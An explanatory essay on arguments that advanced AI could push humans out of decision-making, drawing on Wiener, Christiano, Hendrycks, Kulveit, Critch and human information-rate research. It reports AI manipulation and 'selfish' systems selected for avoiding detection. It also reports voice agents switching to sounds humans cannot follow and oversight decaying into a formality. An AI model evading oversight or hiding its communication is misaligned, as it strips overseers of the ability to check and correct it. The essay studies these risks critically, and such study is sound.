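# Humans as a biological bottleneck: how advanced AI could crowd people out of decision-making

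## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A bottleneck is the step in a process that limits how fast the whole can go. Some researchers expect people to become the bottleneck in many decisions that people now make. People read, think and react at a speed set by their nervous systems, which stays about the same while computers improve. If AI systems also come to judge better than people, banks, ministries and armies will have a reason to remove people from decisions or keep them only as a formality. Both count as exclusion, because people no longer affect the outcome. Other researchers think people can let machines make many decisions and still stay in charge, because people choose the goals and write the rules.

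### One loan, three arrangements

A bank might use an AI system to judge loan applications. The system reads an application, estimates the chance that the applicant will repay, and reaches a yes or no within a second. The bank also employs a loan officer and has to decide where in this process to put her.

With a *human in the loop*, the officer must approve each loan before it takes effect, so the applicant waits while the officer reads the file. With a *human on the loop*, the system grants and refuses loans by itself while the officer watches the results. She can stop a payment, or suspend the system if the refusals start to look odd. With a *human out of the loop*, the system pays out the money before anyone can step in. The officer may read the file later and change the rules for future loans.

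These labels describe who can act and when, but not who shapes the result. Suppose the officer in the loop needs twenty minutes to judge a file properly, which allows her 24 files in an eight-hour day. If the bank sends her 2,400 a day, she has twelve seconds for each and will probably sign whatever the system recommends. The bank then has nominal oversight, meaning human review that exists on paper but rarely changes the outcome. Conversely, a bank where no officer reviews individual loans may still keep firm control of its lending if the directors decide how much risk to take, forbid certain grounds for refusal, and can switch the system off. This is delegation, which means handing a decision to another agent while keeping the power to set its aims and take the decision back.

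Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, sorts arrangements by this second matter: who frames the problem, who can redirect the work and who answers for the result. The spectrum runs from "Pure Human", where bringing in AI would make the decision worse, to "Pure AI", where bringing in a person would. Jadad calls one position in between "Minotaur": the AI system drives the decision while people supervise, handle exceptions or hold a formal override. The bank with the twelve-second reviews belongs there, although its organisation chart would show people in charge. Jadad's main worry is that leaders fail to notice the shift, because people keep the titles, committees and sign-offs after influence has moved to the AI. The paper is a conceptual framework that gives managers terms for this drift but doesn't estimate how common it is.

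### The five premises

The case for expecting exclusion, and for fearing it, comes in many versions. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. AI systems decide faster than people and, in more and more fields, better.
2. Human involvement therefore costs time or quality.
3. Competition punishes those who bear that cost.
4. The people who remain in the process become nominal.
5. People who lose the decisions lose control of the future.

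The "therefore" in the second premise largely holds for time, but it does not follow for quality. If the system needs a second and the officer needs twenty minutes, an applicant who must wait for both waits about twenty minutes. But an officer who is worse than the system on average may still catch an error that the system misses, such as an income typed with one zero too many. The officer and the system together could then make better decisions than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity.

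The third premise is more about institutions than machines. It applies strongly to a bank whose rival approves loans in a minute, but much less to a tax office, which has no rival. It is also weaker if every competitor must follow the same rule. The fourth covers cases where law or habit keeps a person in the process despite competitive pressure to remove them. Somebody could accept all four premises without being troubled, since nobody feels powerless when a computer picks the route of an email. The fifth premise makes the argument alarming, and it needs separate support.

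The first premise already holds more fully for some kinds of work than for others. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a many-step task with little or no instruction between steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The "50% time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, a figure it takes from the news site The Information,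 and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgment lags behind their ability to finish long tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Wiener's warning about slowness

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, raised this worry long before today's AI systems existed, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. *Science* published his lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against a reassuring view of the time, that a machine can contain only what people have put into it and so must always remain open to human interference.

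Wiener accepted much of that view. He allowed that people perhaps cannot build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But they may understand it only long after the machine has finished its task, when their criticism is too late to matter. Because people act slowly, Wiener wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a car that hits a wall before the driver can see the danger and brake. His warning depends only on the part of the first premise about speed, and doesn't require a machine cleverer than its maker. Wiener thought the brain was far superior in "the higher areas of logic" and expected it to keep an advantage at some level for a long time, though he added that the level might keep rising.

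He added that human action works by feedback, so the power to stop a machine is of little use to somebody who doesn't know that it is time to stop it. Discussions of reaction time tend to miss this point. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand, because he no longer senses his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. Faster reflexes would not have saved the owner, because the factory worked faster than news of it reached somebody with the authority to act. Wiener held that such trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales.

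Wiener recommended that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He imagined a machine trained on war games to conduct a push-button war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. His recommendation moves human control from the time the machine acts to the time people instruct it. Optimists who now say that humans can rule by setting goals rely on the same shift, and Wiener's examples show how closely the instructions must match what people want.

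### Drift, dependence and numbers

Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, introduced a wide public to a different route to the same outcome. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He quoted a long passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's book reveals only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. It comes from his manifesto, which two American newspapers printed under duress to try to end the bombings. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

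Kaczynski assumed that machines could do everything better than people. He expected people to drift into dependence on them, rather than surrender power on purpose or have machines seize it. People would hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions brought better results. Meanwhile, society would grow more complex, until people could no longer intelligently make the decisions that keep it running. By then they would have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions", since switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

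Kaczynski's argument does not depend on speed. Wiener's driver understands what has gone wrong but brakes too late, whereas Kaczynski's citizens would still not know what to choose if they had a year to decide. He also argued that people would come to depend on the machines, which matters for delegation because the power to take back a decision is worth little if nobody can use it without serious harm. But the passage gives no reason for its crucial step, that society must become too complex for people to understand even when very capable machines can explain it to them. Kaczynski also allowed for another outcome, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems. Most people would lose their part in decisions there too, but to other people rather than to machines.

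Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), put the worry in economic terms in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, a post on his blog dated 23 August 2014 (Christiano, 2014). He predicted faster growth, falling wages and, more tentatively, a future no longer shaped by human values alone. He wrote that it becomes harder for people to control events directly once machines do nearly all productive work, "including management, investment, and the design of new machines".

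*Three impacts of machine intelligence* uses PepsiCo as its example. A company today remains subject to human interests because it consists of people who are legally bound to serve other people. Christiano found it less and less plausible, as the economy grows, that humans would keep making all of a company's decisions about goals, even with ever more elaborate assistants. He pictured some fraction of 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, at least a thousand per manager, and then ten times as many. Even a quick and wise manager would run out of attention. The AI systems that people leave alone would also outperform the ones that people manage closely, and would come to outnumber them. This is an early form of the third premise. The later argument about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps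 without any sudden takeover, depends on the same reasoning.

Christiano flagged this part of the post as speculative. He thought coordination, through political regulation or agreement among researchers, was more likely to prevent this outcome than the other two he predicted. He expected such regulation to reduce welfare less than holding back growth or protecting wages would.

### The car that nobody drives

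The tidiest statement of the argument is from August 2024, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence and arguments about the future of AI. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (x-risk is short for existential risk) begins with the claim that "Human control of a car may soon become disadvantageous and rare." The same may then happen to every other use of human judgment. According to the argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people give them most decisions where competence matters. AI systems also gain decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their superior decision-making lets them manipulate situations. People therefore lose control of the future, and it turns out badly by human standards.

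Two of these steps go beyond the five premises above. Manipulation is a separate danger, and ordinary purchasing decisions by banks and ministries would be enough to exclude people without it. A future outside human control also doesn't have to be bad. Christiano allowed that machines might make decisions that serve human interests, or might share human values. AI Impacts also leaves some of its assumptions unstated. It moves from "more competent" to "most decisions" without discussing the cost of human involvement, the pressure of competition or the possibility that people are kept on as a formality, and most of the evidence concerns these three points.

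The car example also gives some support to the other side. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up hundreds of small decisions about steering and braking but still decides where the car goes. AI Impacts makes a similar point in its main counterargument: people do not usually seem to lose power by owning programs far superior to themselves, even when those programs make many decisions on their owners' behalf. Its companion list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, adds that people already live alongside companies more competent than any individual without being overpowered by them. People could likewise keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make the systems compete for users. The fifth premise depends mainly on whether this reassurance still holds when AI chooses the destination as well as the route.

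### Slow, inaccurate, expensive

AI Impacts notes that its argument may work with different kinds of AI superiority, and names quality of thought, cheapness and speed. The corresponding complaints about people are that they are inaccurate, expensive and slow. Writers often group these complaints together. Jadad, for instance, describes the cases that suit Pure AI as those in which autonomous systems are "faster, cheaper, safer, more reliable, or more effective". But each complaint needs different evidence, and fixing one problem may not fix another.

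Slowness matters only when delay does harm. If the loan applicant doesn't need the money until Friday, the officer can spend twenty minutes on the file without harming the applicant. An inaccurate officer, though, may keep misjudging who will repay even with a week for each file. Human review is also expensive, because the bank pays a salary for work the system could do for almost nothing, but the bank will accept that expense if a law imposes it on every other bank too.

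Slowness can also become an expense. The bank with 2,400 applications a day could clear its backlog and give each application a proper twenty minutes by hiring a hundred officers, but its wage bill would be large. Hiring helps because the files are independent of one another and each can wait twenty minutes. It doesn't help when a single decision must be made within a fraction of a second, since a hundred people react no faster than one. This is true of two of Jadad's own examples of Pure AI, high-frequency trading and cyber defence against attacks that move faster than a human team can. In such cases, hiring more people can't solve the problem, even if their judgment, given time, would be better than the AI's.

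Speed can also refer to the pace of events. AI Impacts, in its list of ten arguments, separates "loss of control via speed" from loss of control via inferiority. In the speed argument, AI might change technology and society so quickly that people no longer have time to make considered choices, even if they still sign every document. AI Impacts lists two replies. It isn't clear that AI will produce such rapid change, and AI may also speed up human participation. A loan officer with a good summary may need five minutes instead of twenty, although she then depends on the system for the summary.

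## How slow are people compared with AI systems?

Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. They converted existing measurements to bits per second, drawing on most of a century of laboratory work and on records from typing, video games and memory contests. They ran no experiments of their own.

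### Ten bits per second

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can single out one item among 2^20, or about a million. When one answer is likelier than the other, the answer tells less on average. The general formula comes from Claude Shannon's information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible action, and the sum runs over all of them. If a loan officer approves half of all applications, each decision carries one bit of information. If she approves 99 in every 100, each decision carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the outcome is easy to predict.

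Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and a word has about five characters. With 27 equally likely characters to choose from, each keystroke would carry almost five bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit, which gives:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

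Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters. The calculation excludes differences that don't matter to the task, such as whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds.

Other activities give rates from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp flashes | about 5 |
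| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube, then solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising drawn objects | 30–50 |

The speech figure comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). It is the information in a syllable, between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language, multiplied by the number of syllables spoken per second, as CNRS explains in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. Speakers of languages with more informative syllables say fewer of them per second, so the rate stays near 39 bits per second. Zheng and Meister think the true rate is lower because the calculation doesn't account for much of the redundancy in speech.

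Their reading figure is rough too. They count each letter as one bit, and the eye takes in seven to nine letters each time it rests on a spot, which lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds. Ordinary readers are slower than this suggests. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction in English. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is about 20 bits per second.

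The billion bits of sensory input are what the eye's receptors could carry at full capacity. One cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about six million of them. The retina then compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. Why the brain takes in so much and uses so little is a puzzle for neuroscience, but it has little bearing on who makes decisions. A loan officer is limited by how slowly she understands a file and makes a choice, and she doesn't need all the detail her eyes take in to do either.

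### What the estimate leaves out

Most critics accept the figure for conscious tasks. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called those findings "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). Sauerbrei and a colleague, Pruszynski, made the fuller objection that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information (reported in Xie and Alanwar, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Meister acknowledges in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that the survey covers mostly conscious activity, though he knows of no proven case in which unconscious processing is much faster.

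Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in a higher number, estimates that human movement carries about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. The estimate is too high because it assumes that every joint can take any position at any moment, while a walker's hips and knees move together in a predictable rhythm. Five bits per keystroke is too high for a typist for the same reason.

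Other researchers question whether there is a single limit. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that people process information faster as a tracking task gets harder. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the mental work of selecting what deserves attention, at only 3 to 4 bits per second. Ten bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude. It may be badly wrong for a pilot or a surgeon, whose skill is partly in the hands. The objections about walking and balance hardly apply to approving a loan or a budget, which takes deliberate thought.

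### Pages, tokens and copies

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The speed depends on the model, the hardware and the number of users, so this section assumes a round figure of 100 tokens a second for one running copy. That is 4,500 words a minute, about 38 times as fast as the advanced typist writes and 19 times as fast as Brysbaert's average adult reads. At a tenth of this speed, a copy would still write faster than the average adult reads.

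The gap is wider for reading than for writing, because a model can process many tokens of a document in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. A person needs seven hours to read 100,000 words of case files. If a model reads 5,000 tokens a second, again an assumed round figure, it finishes the same files in under half a minute. Reading them that fast doesn't mean it judges them well, but the officer who has twelve seconds for each loan application can read only about 48 words of it, so she can hardly judge it at all.

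The number of copies matters more than the speed of each one. A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as the available hardware allows. Christiano imagined at least a thousand machine workers for each human manager. At the assumed speed, a thousand copies would write 270 million words an hour, and almost 19,000 people would have to read without a break to keep up. A manager would instead read summaries or a small sample, so her control would depend on how well a person or another AI system had chosen what to show her.

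A person, by contrast, can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the mismatch between what the brain takes in and what it uses would be smaller "if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel". Copying an AI system speeds up only work that can be divided into independent parts. A thousand copies can check a thousand contracts at once, but they can't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

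Dividing 100 tokens by 10 bits does not give a speed ratio. At one bit per character, 100 tokens would carry roughly 400 to 500 bits, but Zheng and Meister count only the information that makes a difference to a task. Suppose a model writes 2,000 words of reasoning and then refuses a loan. If approval and refusal were equally likely, the refusal carries one bit, the same as a loan officer's refusal after twenty minutes with the file. The officer decided at less than a thousandth of a bit per second, but that rate doesn't measure how well she decided.

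A fairer comparison is how long a person and an AI system each take to do the same task equally well. METR's time horizons don't show this because they don't include how long the AI agent took.

Human speed also shapes the language in which AI systems communicate. Xie and Alanwar describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began a conversation in English, then switched to modem-like sounds once each had confirmed that the other was an AI. Xie and Alanwar consider the switch reasonable, since the pace of spoken language suits human listeners and machines aren't limited to it. But no human supervisor could follow the sounds, so people who want to check what AI systems tell one another may have to accept slower communication.

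### A powerful brain with a narrow outlet

People also find it hard to pass on what they have worked out. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, expresses this as a ratio, which he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication rate

Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels, because people can compute far more than they can communicate. He divided the computing speed of a desktop computer of the time, about 10 billion operations per second, by its communication rate of about a billion bits per second and got 10. For a human, he used 10^18 operations per second and about 100 bits per second and got 10^16.

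The human figure is uncertain. The 10^18 is an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which may be far more than the useful computing a brain does, and Lawrence puts a question mark beside it. Computers have also changed since 2017, but even if the machine ratio were now a thousand times higher, the human ratio would still be a trillion times as high.

The difference in speed matters most when several people decide together, because adding people slows a decision down and adding copies of an AI model hardly does. Ten bankers with different impressions of a borrower need a meeting to compare them, and much of what they noticed will never come up. Ten copies of a model can exchange their complete working notes almost at once.

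Lawrence also points out that people make up for communicating slowly by relying on what they already share, so a little information can mean a great deal. He retells a scene that a screenwriter described to him, in which a man comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill. He goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she understands that he knows.

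Delegation also relies on short messages. A director who says "lend as we did last year, but take less risk on property" can redirect a whole bank in a few seconds, if whoever carries out the instruction understands it as she does. People can therefore control a great deal while communicating slowly. Wiener's worry about badly specified purposes applies here, since an AI system may not share the background that makes such a short instruction safe.

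### Would a wire into the brain help?

Elon Musk has proposed to increase the rate at which people can send information. His company Neuralink develops brain-computer interfaces, devices that record or stimulate the activity of neurons directly. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. They predict that Musk's brain would still send only about 10 bits per second through the implant, a rate that a telephone could carry.

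The prediction rests on evidence that finger speed isn't what limits people. The speedcuber in the table spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube before he put on the blindfold. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in information at 11.8 bits per second during a phase that requires little hand movement. Meister concludes in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people's silent reading rate and most efficient listening rate are highly similar. Because people read and listen at similar speeds, the limit on input is probably understanding rather than sight or hearing.

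The implants that Zheng and Meister cite were slower than a healthy person's hands. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded speech at up to 62 words a minute. Such devices can greatly help paralysed patients who can't speak, but helping a bank director keep pace with a thousand AI agents is a different purpose.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why extra electrodes may not help much. Jiang distinguishes between how many neural signals a device can record, how much a computer can decode from them, and how much of this the person has selected and confirmed as what she means. More electrodes increase the first and often the second. But a word active in the brain may be one the speaker is considering and about to reject, and a person may prepare a movement and then cancel it. The device has to determine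 which signals reflect what the person has chosen, and forming and confirming a choice takes time.

If the system waits for the person to confirm her choice, she remains the slow step. It can avoid the wait by acting on a signal she has not confirmed, but then it may be acting on a prediction of her choice. Her claim to have made the decision gets weaker the further ahead of her the system acts.

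Jiang does expect real gains, for example from software that predicts intended words so that users make fewer selections. The case against large gains is strong but not conclusive, because he leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that speech and movement fail to express, which he treats as a question for experiment.

How much faster people could take in information is even less settled. The officer spends her twenty minutes reading and weighing and only a moment answering, so understanding faster would help her more than answering faster. Jiang argues that nobody can simply upload a bodily skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the learner's own muscles and senses. He sets aside the transfer of purely semantic knowledge, which is the kind an officer would need.

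### When thinking is not what takes the time

These comparisons cover only thinking time, but many decisions involve more waiting than thinking. Suppose a company runs a drug trial that follows patients for a year, then takes a month to decide whether to sell the drug. If an AI system made that decision in a second, the whole process would take twelve months instead of thirteen, a saving of less than 8 percent. Builders would still have to wait for steel to be delivered, and a government that wanted a new mandate would have to wait for an election.

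Zheng and Meister similarly observe that people in general need their full 10 bits per second only in the worst situations, and that most of the time their surroundings change much more slowly. When things change that slowly, a person can think for an afternoon without delaying anything.

Some of these waits are more likely to last than others. Faster thinking doesn't speed up the course of a disease, although an AI system might pick better experiments and so need fewer of them. A negotiation is slow partly because the people on the other side also have to read, consult and reply. If both sides hand the talks to AI agents, much of that delay disappears, and the remaining humans become the slow step. Election dates and notice periods are set by law, so they protect time for human thought only as long as people choose not to shorten them.

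Slow processes can also overwhelm a person if there are enough of them, as the loan applications did. A director who must spend an hour a month making decisions about each of 500 research projects needs 500 hours a month but works about 160. AI systems that can start and run many projects at once make this overload more likely, even if none of the projects moves faster.

People's surroundings could also speed up. Zheng and Meister note that engineers designed today's roads and junctions for drivers who process 10 bits per second. Once people no longer drive, they suggest, society could rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and people should then avoid them as snails should avoid a highway. The remark is partly a joke, but financial markets have already made much of this change, and trades there finish before a person can react.

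## Why would competitors take people out of decisions?

The argument that AI will crowd people out of decisions depends on competition as well as human slowness. A bank that answers at once must be able to take customers from a slower one.

### From falling behind to disappearing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that AI systems will make better and faster decisions than managers about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Firms would then gain by handing over authority as well as routine work. A firm that insisted on strict human oversight would give up some of that gain, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be large enough to make the firm uncompetitive.

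Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can keep closely supervising AI systems that do a firm's work, because the work will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". The firm could slow its systems to a pace that its staff can check, but it would lose the advantage the systems give it. Or the staff could check less and less of the work, until the oversight is nominal.

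Some firms may refuse to hand decisions to AI, but Kulveit and colleagues write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". If these firms shrink while firms that rely more on AI grow, people will make a smaller share of the economy's decisions, even if no firm changes its policy.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several other pressures to replace people with AI, none of which requires AI systems to scheme against humans. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, so investors will prefer businesses that grow this way to those that must train people for years. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but face few equivalents for AI. And once firms expect to automate a task, they have less reason to teach it to anyone, which can weaken oversight. A bank that stops training loan officers will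 eventually employ nobody who can judge a loan application, so its reviews will be worth little even if it wants to keep them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how far a closely supervised firm falls behind. The gap could be small where most of the delay has other causes, as when a mortgage waits weeks for surveys. The argument is also weaker when a bank's board only caps total risk and checks one loan file in a hundred, since this slows lending very little.

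### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, none of which mentions genes:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
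- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions. Firms adapt them to different tasks and restrict them in different ways. Developers build new systems from the designs, data and code of old ones. Firms copy the systems that work well and drop the rest.

Suppose firms run 100 AI systems that wait for a person's approval and 100 that act alone. If the second group doubles every year and the first stays the same size, then after five years 97 percent of the systems (3,200 of 3,300) will act alone, even though no firm has dismissed a reviewer.

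Hendrycks also tells a story, which he labels speculative, of how a company might stop reviewing its AI's work. At first people check the output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer tasks. For example, after a year of having the AI write adverts from detailed descriptions, the company finds it quicker to ask for a whole campaign. Vaguer tasks need wider powers, so the company gives the AI access to bank accounts and lets it hire and fire people. Each choice looks sensible at the time. But a year without corrections is weak evidence of safety if serious errors come once in ten years, or if the checkers had stopped looking closely.

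Hendrycks goes further and argues that selection will favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend it. A system under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one under the rule "don't break the law", so he expects it to do better and firms to copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies the term to AI systems that help people build more intelligent successors that people understand less well.

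His historical evidence comes from AI development. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing millions of games and became far stronger, but people can't easily see why it chooses a move. Developers accepted this loss of transparency because they wanted performance. Here competition overrode a safety property, though that property concerns how people build systems rather than who approves the systems' decisions.

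Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will happen but not which traits it will favour. That depends on who does the selecting and what they reward. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and breed at different rates, and centuries of selection by people have made them tamer than wolves. Hendrycks himself accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition his argument relies on.

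### Firms that trade with one another

Both arguments so far concern people inside a firm. In a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch considered what happens between firms. He imagines software that recommends business decisions and proves able to do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster and can handle more deals at once, so they begin to trade mainly with one another, first in materials, property, construction and utilities. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

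The web then puts pressure on institutions that never chose to automate. Its companies lose time waiting for banks run by people, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records they used to audit. Board members keep their seats but can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content.

A bank that keeps its loan officer may lose business partners as well as customers, because suppliers that have automated would rather deal with a bank that answers in a second. The bank loses little business this way while few firms are automated, but it loses more as its partners automate, so it may be unable to keep a human reviewer next year even if it could last year.

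Critch tells the story in three versions to show that the outcome depends little on the details. In the first, companies automate managers before engineers, and in the second, they automate engineers first. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must follow or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. It hardly matters who is in front. He concludes that fixing one AI system or one company won't be enough if competitive pressure keeps producing the same result, and that people may need to reduce that pressure.

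Critch's story is weakest where it moves from automated companies to companies that no longer serve anybody. A company could automate every job, including management, and trade inside the web at full speed while still paying its profits to human shareholders who can replace its software. The story must also assume that the software's real objectives drift away from the owners' interests and that the owners can't correct them. Critch also notes that races to the top on safety have happened before, and that competition probably works differently from one industry to another.

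### Two banks

All these arguments depend on firms having a reason to delegate even when every firm would be better off if none did. A game between two banks shows how that can happen. Each bank either has its officers review loans or delegates lending to an AI system. The numbers are invented profits, with Bank A's listed first.

| | Bank B reviews | Bank B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A reviews** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
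| **Bank A delegates** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one bank delegates its loan decisions to AI, it attracts borrowers with instant answers and earns 5, while its rival earns 1. If both delegate, neither can win customers from the other by being faster, and both make loans that nobody has checked, so each earns 2.

If Bank B reviews, Bank A earns 3 by reviewing and 5 by delegating. If Bank B delegates, Bank A earns 1 by reviewing and 2 by delegating. Bank A should therefore delegate in either case. Game theorists say that delegation *dominates*, because it earns more whatever the other bank does. Bank B reasons the same way, so both banks delegate and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both reviewing.

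Next, suppose a regulator charges each delegating bank 3 for the harm that its unchecked decisions do to others.

| | Bank B reviews | Bank B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A reviews** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Bank A delegates** | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |

If Bank B reviews, Bank A now earns 3 by reviewing and 2 by delegating. If Bank B delegates, Bank A earns 1 by reviewing and loses 1 by delegating. Bank A therefore does better by reviewing, whatever Bank B does. The AI system is as fast and accurate as before, but the charge has made reviewing more profitable than delegating, so competition now favors review.

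Delegating gains a bank 2 when its rival reviews and 1 when its rival delegates, so a charge below 1 leaves delegation dominant and a charge above 2 makes review dominant. Between 1 and 2, each bank wants to do the opposite of the other, so one delegates and the other reviews. Banks will also discount a penalty they may escape. If the regulator detects only half the harm, a bank facing a charge of 3 expects to pay 1.5 on average, and the charge must exceed 4 to make both banks review.

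The banks could also escape the trap by themselves if they expect to keep competing. Each could review loans as long as the other does, and delegate permanently if the other delegates. A bank that delegates first would then earn 5 in that round and 2 in every later one, instead of 3 in every round. The threat of retaliation is enough to prevent this if each round has at least a two-in-three chance of being followed by another. But each bank must be able to see what the other is doing, and a rival that spends twelve seconds on each loan can claim that it still reviews them all. The arrangement is even harder to police in an industry with hundreds of firms.

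In the game, the case for excluding people depends on who bears the harm from errors. A bank's bad loans already reduce its profits. But the bank doesn't bear the full harm to a creditworthy applicant it wrongly refuses, and it may not bear the damage to other banks if many lenders make the same mistake at once. Competition puts the most pressure on firms to drop human review where errors harm outsiders.

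Suppose instead that the system lends so well that both banks earn 4 when both delegate, and nobody outside suffers. Delegating is still the better choice for each bank whatever the other does, but now it leaves both better off. People would lose their role in lending because the machine does it better, and a regulator would have no harm to charge the banks for.

### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in 2023 that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 percent, had predicted disaster without building a formal model of this kind. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models.

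Cowen wanted the model to include people's choices about which AI systems to keep. He argued that people recommend the systems that please them, so AI systems will evolve to please people, at least for a while. He also doubted that customers would mostly choose ruthless systems, since few employers look for ruthless assistants. Hendrycks's paper offers a partial answer, which is that people can only reward what they notice. A system that merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. Similarly, people who try to train a system to tell the truth are rewarding it for saying what they believe is true.

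Cowen also drew on the principal-agent contract, in which someone who hires another party ties its reward to its results. Economists have studied for decades how owners can get good work from managers they can't always watch. Cowen suggested that an owner might get the best possible result from an AI system that is indifferent to risk. A risk-averse system will do too little, and its owner will stop investing in it if it does nothing useful.

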